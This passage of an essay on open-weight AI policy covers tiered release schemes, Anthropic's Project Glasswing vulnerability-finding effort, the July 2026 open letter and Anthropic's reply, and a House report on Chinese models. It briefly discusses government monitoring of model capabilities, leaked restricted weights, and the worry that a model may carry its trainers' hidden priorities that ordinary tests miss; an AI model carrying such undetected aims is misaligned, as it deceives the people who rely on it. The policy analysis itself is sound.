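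The weights and the data therefore need separate decisions, since publishing the data exposes people more but also lets outsiders check more. A developer might reasonably decide as follows:

| Model | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on old books | Publish | Publish |
| Moderately capable model trained on web pages | Publish if extraction tests find little personal information | Offer search and secure access |
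| Model that is very good at hacking, trained on openly licensed code | Delay or withhold | Publish, unless this would help others rebuild the model |
| Model trained on hospital records | Keep in a secure environment | Keep in a secure environment |

The third row has an exception because Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing data and code along with the weights gives attackers more to work with.

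### Monitoring and tiers

The US government considered these questions in 2024, after President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the government concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that it should build the capacity to monitor models and to act as they became more capable. This advice was sensible at the time and fits what Kapoor and colleagues found that year. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and open models have since become far more capable.

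If officials monitor open models and act only once they see one causing serious harm, they will be too late to stop that model, because its release cannot be reversed. They can get some warning by watching closed models, which have so far reached each level of ability some months before open ones. But they would then have to restrict open models based on a forecast, which the 2024 advice was meant to avoid.

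Tiered release replaces the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose making each model as open as its developer can show to be safe. Most models would stay freely available. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't let them copy the weights.

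Under Tse and colleagues' three-zone system, developers can publish green models, must restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, though Z.ai's two-week wait was more a short delay than a lasting restriction.

Developers make many of the decisions in both schemes, whereas Toh and Jain want regulators to make them. They propose one tier for learning, one for research and business, and one for frontier models, which nobody could download. A regulator would assess a model's capability, autonomy, intended field and demonstrated safety, and choose the tier based on the most worrying of these. A model that can work for long periods with authority to act on its own would tend to go in the frontier tier. Many current coding agents probably fit that description, so the scheme could close a large share of the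 models that people now download.

Vetted downloads are the weakest part of these proposals. Meta limited its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights were soon circulating publicly. One dishonest or careless researcher can make restricted weights public. Sandboxes avoid this, but they make researchers depend on the developer again, which open weights were supposed to end. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

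### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried another approach in April 2026, giving defenders a head start. It had concluded that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public and instead gave access to large technology companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

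The project delayed access to a hosted model, and Anthropic never proposed to publish the weights. But a developer of open models could also delay a release, and the project's results give some indication of what a delay can achieve.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. It found another flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers fixed both. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June.

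Fixing software flaws has been much slower than finding them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company's scans had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but people had been able to check only about 6,000. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records by November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes since September. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

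VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and its comparison makes the project look worse than it was. Many of the findings were still unchecked, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the public records cover only open-source software, so they omit fixes that Microsoft or Cisco makes to its own products. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed as fixed, or about 12%, which is still a small share for a head start of almost eight months.

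The delay gave defenders about five months before GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test. That time was useful, but it wasn't enough to fix most of what Mythos Preview had found. A longer delay would have helped only if there were enough people to check reports and write fixes. In the delay example, *s* therefore depends on the number of maintainers as well as the number of months they get.

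Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the decision with OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 in 2019, and suggested that it had elements of a publicity stunt even if the caution was justified. The comparison is only partly fair, because Mythos Preview had found real flaws that maintainers fixed, while the fears about GPT-2 were mostly predictions. A stronger criticism is that Anthropic chose who would get the head start, so a small company outside the project faced the same attackers without the same help. In October Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

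### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned the question of open weights into a political dispute. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). On 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

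The signatories argue that open weights let more businesses use AI, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that closed models can also fail or be stolen. They want the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

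That last demand is the weakest part of the letter. Waiting for demonstrated harm works for a product that its maker can recall, but not for weights that people have already copied. The argument about defenders is better, and the Hugging Face intrusion supports it. But one case can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

Many signatories would also profit from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and hundreds of smaller companies could build products without paying a frontier developer. Google and OpenAI, which earn money from closed models, didn't sign at first but later did, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported. The companies that signed ask the government to invest in shared datasets, but they don't offer to publish the data behind their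 own models.

Anthropic didn't sign, and three days later Dario Amodei published the company's reply. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

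He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

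Amodei rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He thought tests should settle such questions. But a test can show only whether a model could help make the virus, so officials would still have to estimate how many people would try and how fast a vaccine would arrive.

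Anthropic has commercial interests at stake too. David Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business. Controls on chips and distillation would hurt its Chinese competitors, and closed developers may pass a safety test more easily because their filters and monitoring count in their favour. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, since filters and monitoring do reduce misuse. Testing every developer's models would also solve the problem of developers releasing early because they expect their rivals to. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global for this to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. He left open how capable a model must be before it has to be tested, and what happens if it fails.

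### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, announced the results of a seven-month investigation in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They worry mainly about where the models come from. They compare Chinese models with Huawei equipment, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove.

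The committees found that American companies already rely on Chinese models. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and its support service, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, which signed the July letter, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

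The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. China can't switch off a model that Airbnb has downloaded, so Airbnb depends on Chinese developers mainly for future versions, which may become harder to get. The committees point to new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and to reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) also suggests that limits may become necessary, although President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source AI in July.

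The chairs also warn that a Chinese model reflects the priorities of the people who trained it, and that ordinary tests may not detect them. This is true of a model from any country, and is another reason to let outsiders examine the training data.

The report makes 12 recommendations, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). They include building American open-weight models, recording which models a product contains, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

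The two chairs want the United States to win a contest with China, and they consulted American frontier developers that compete with Chinese companies. Their proposals could make the government less dependent on a rival but would do little about misuse. A criminal can download a Chinese model whatever the rules for federal contractors, and an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as easy to misuse.
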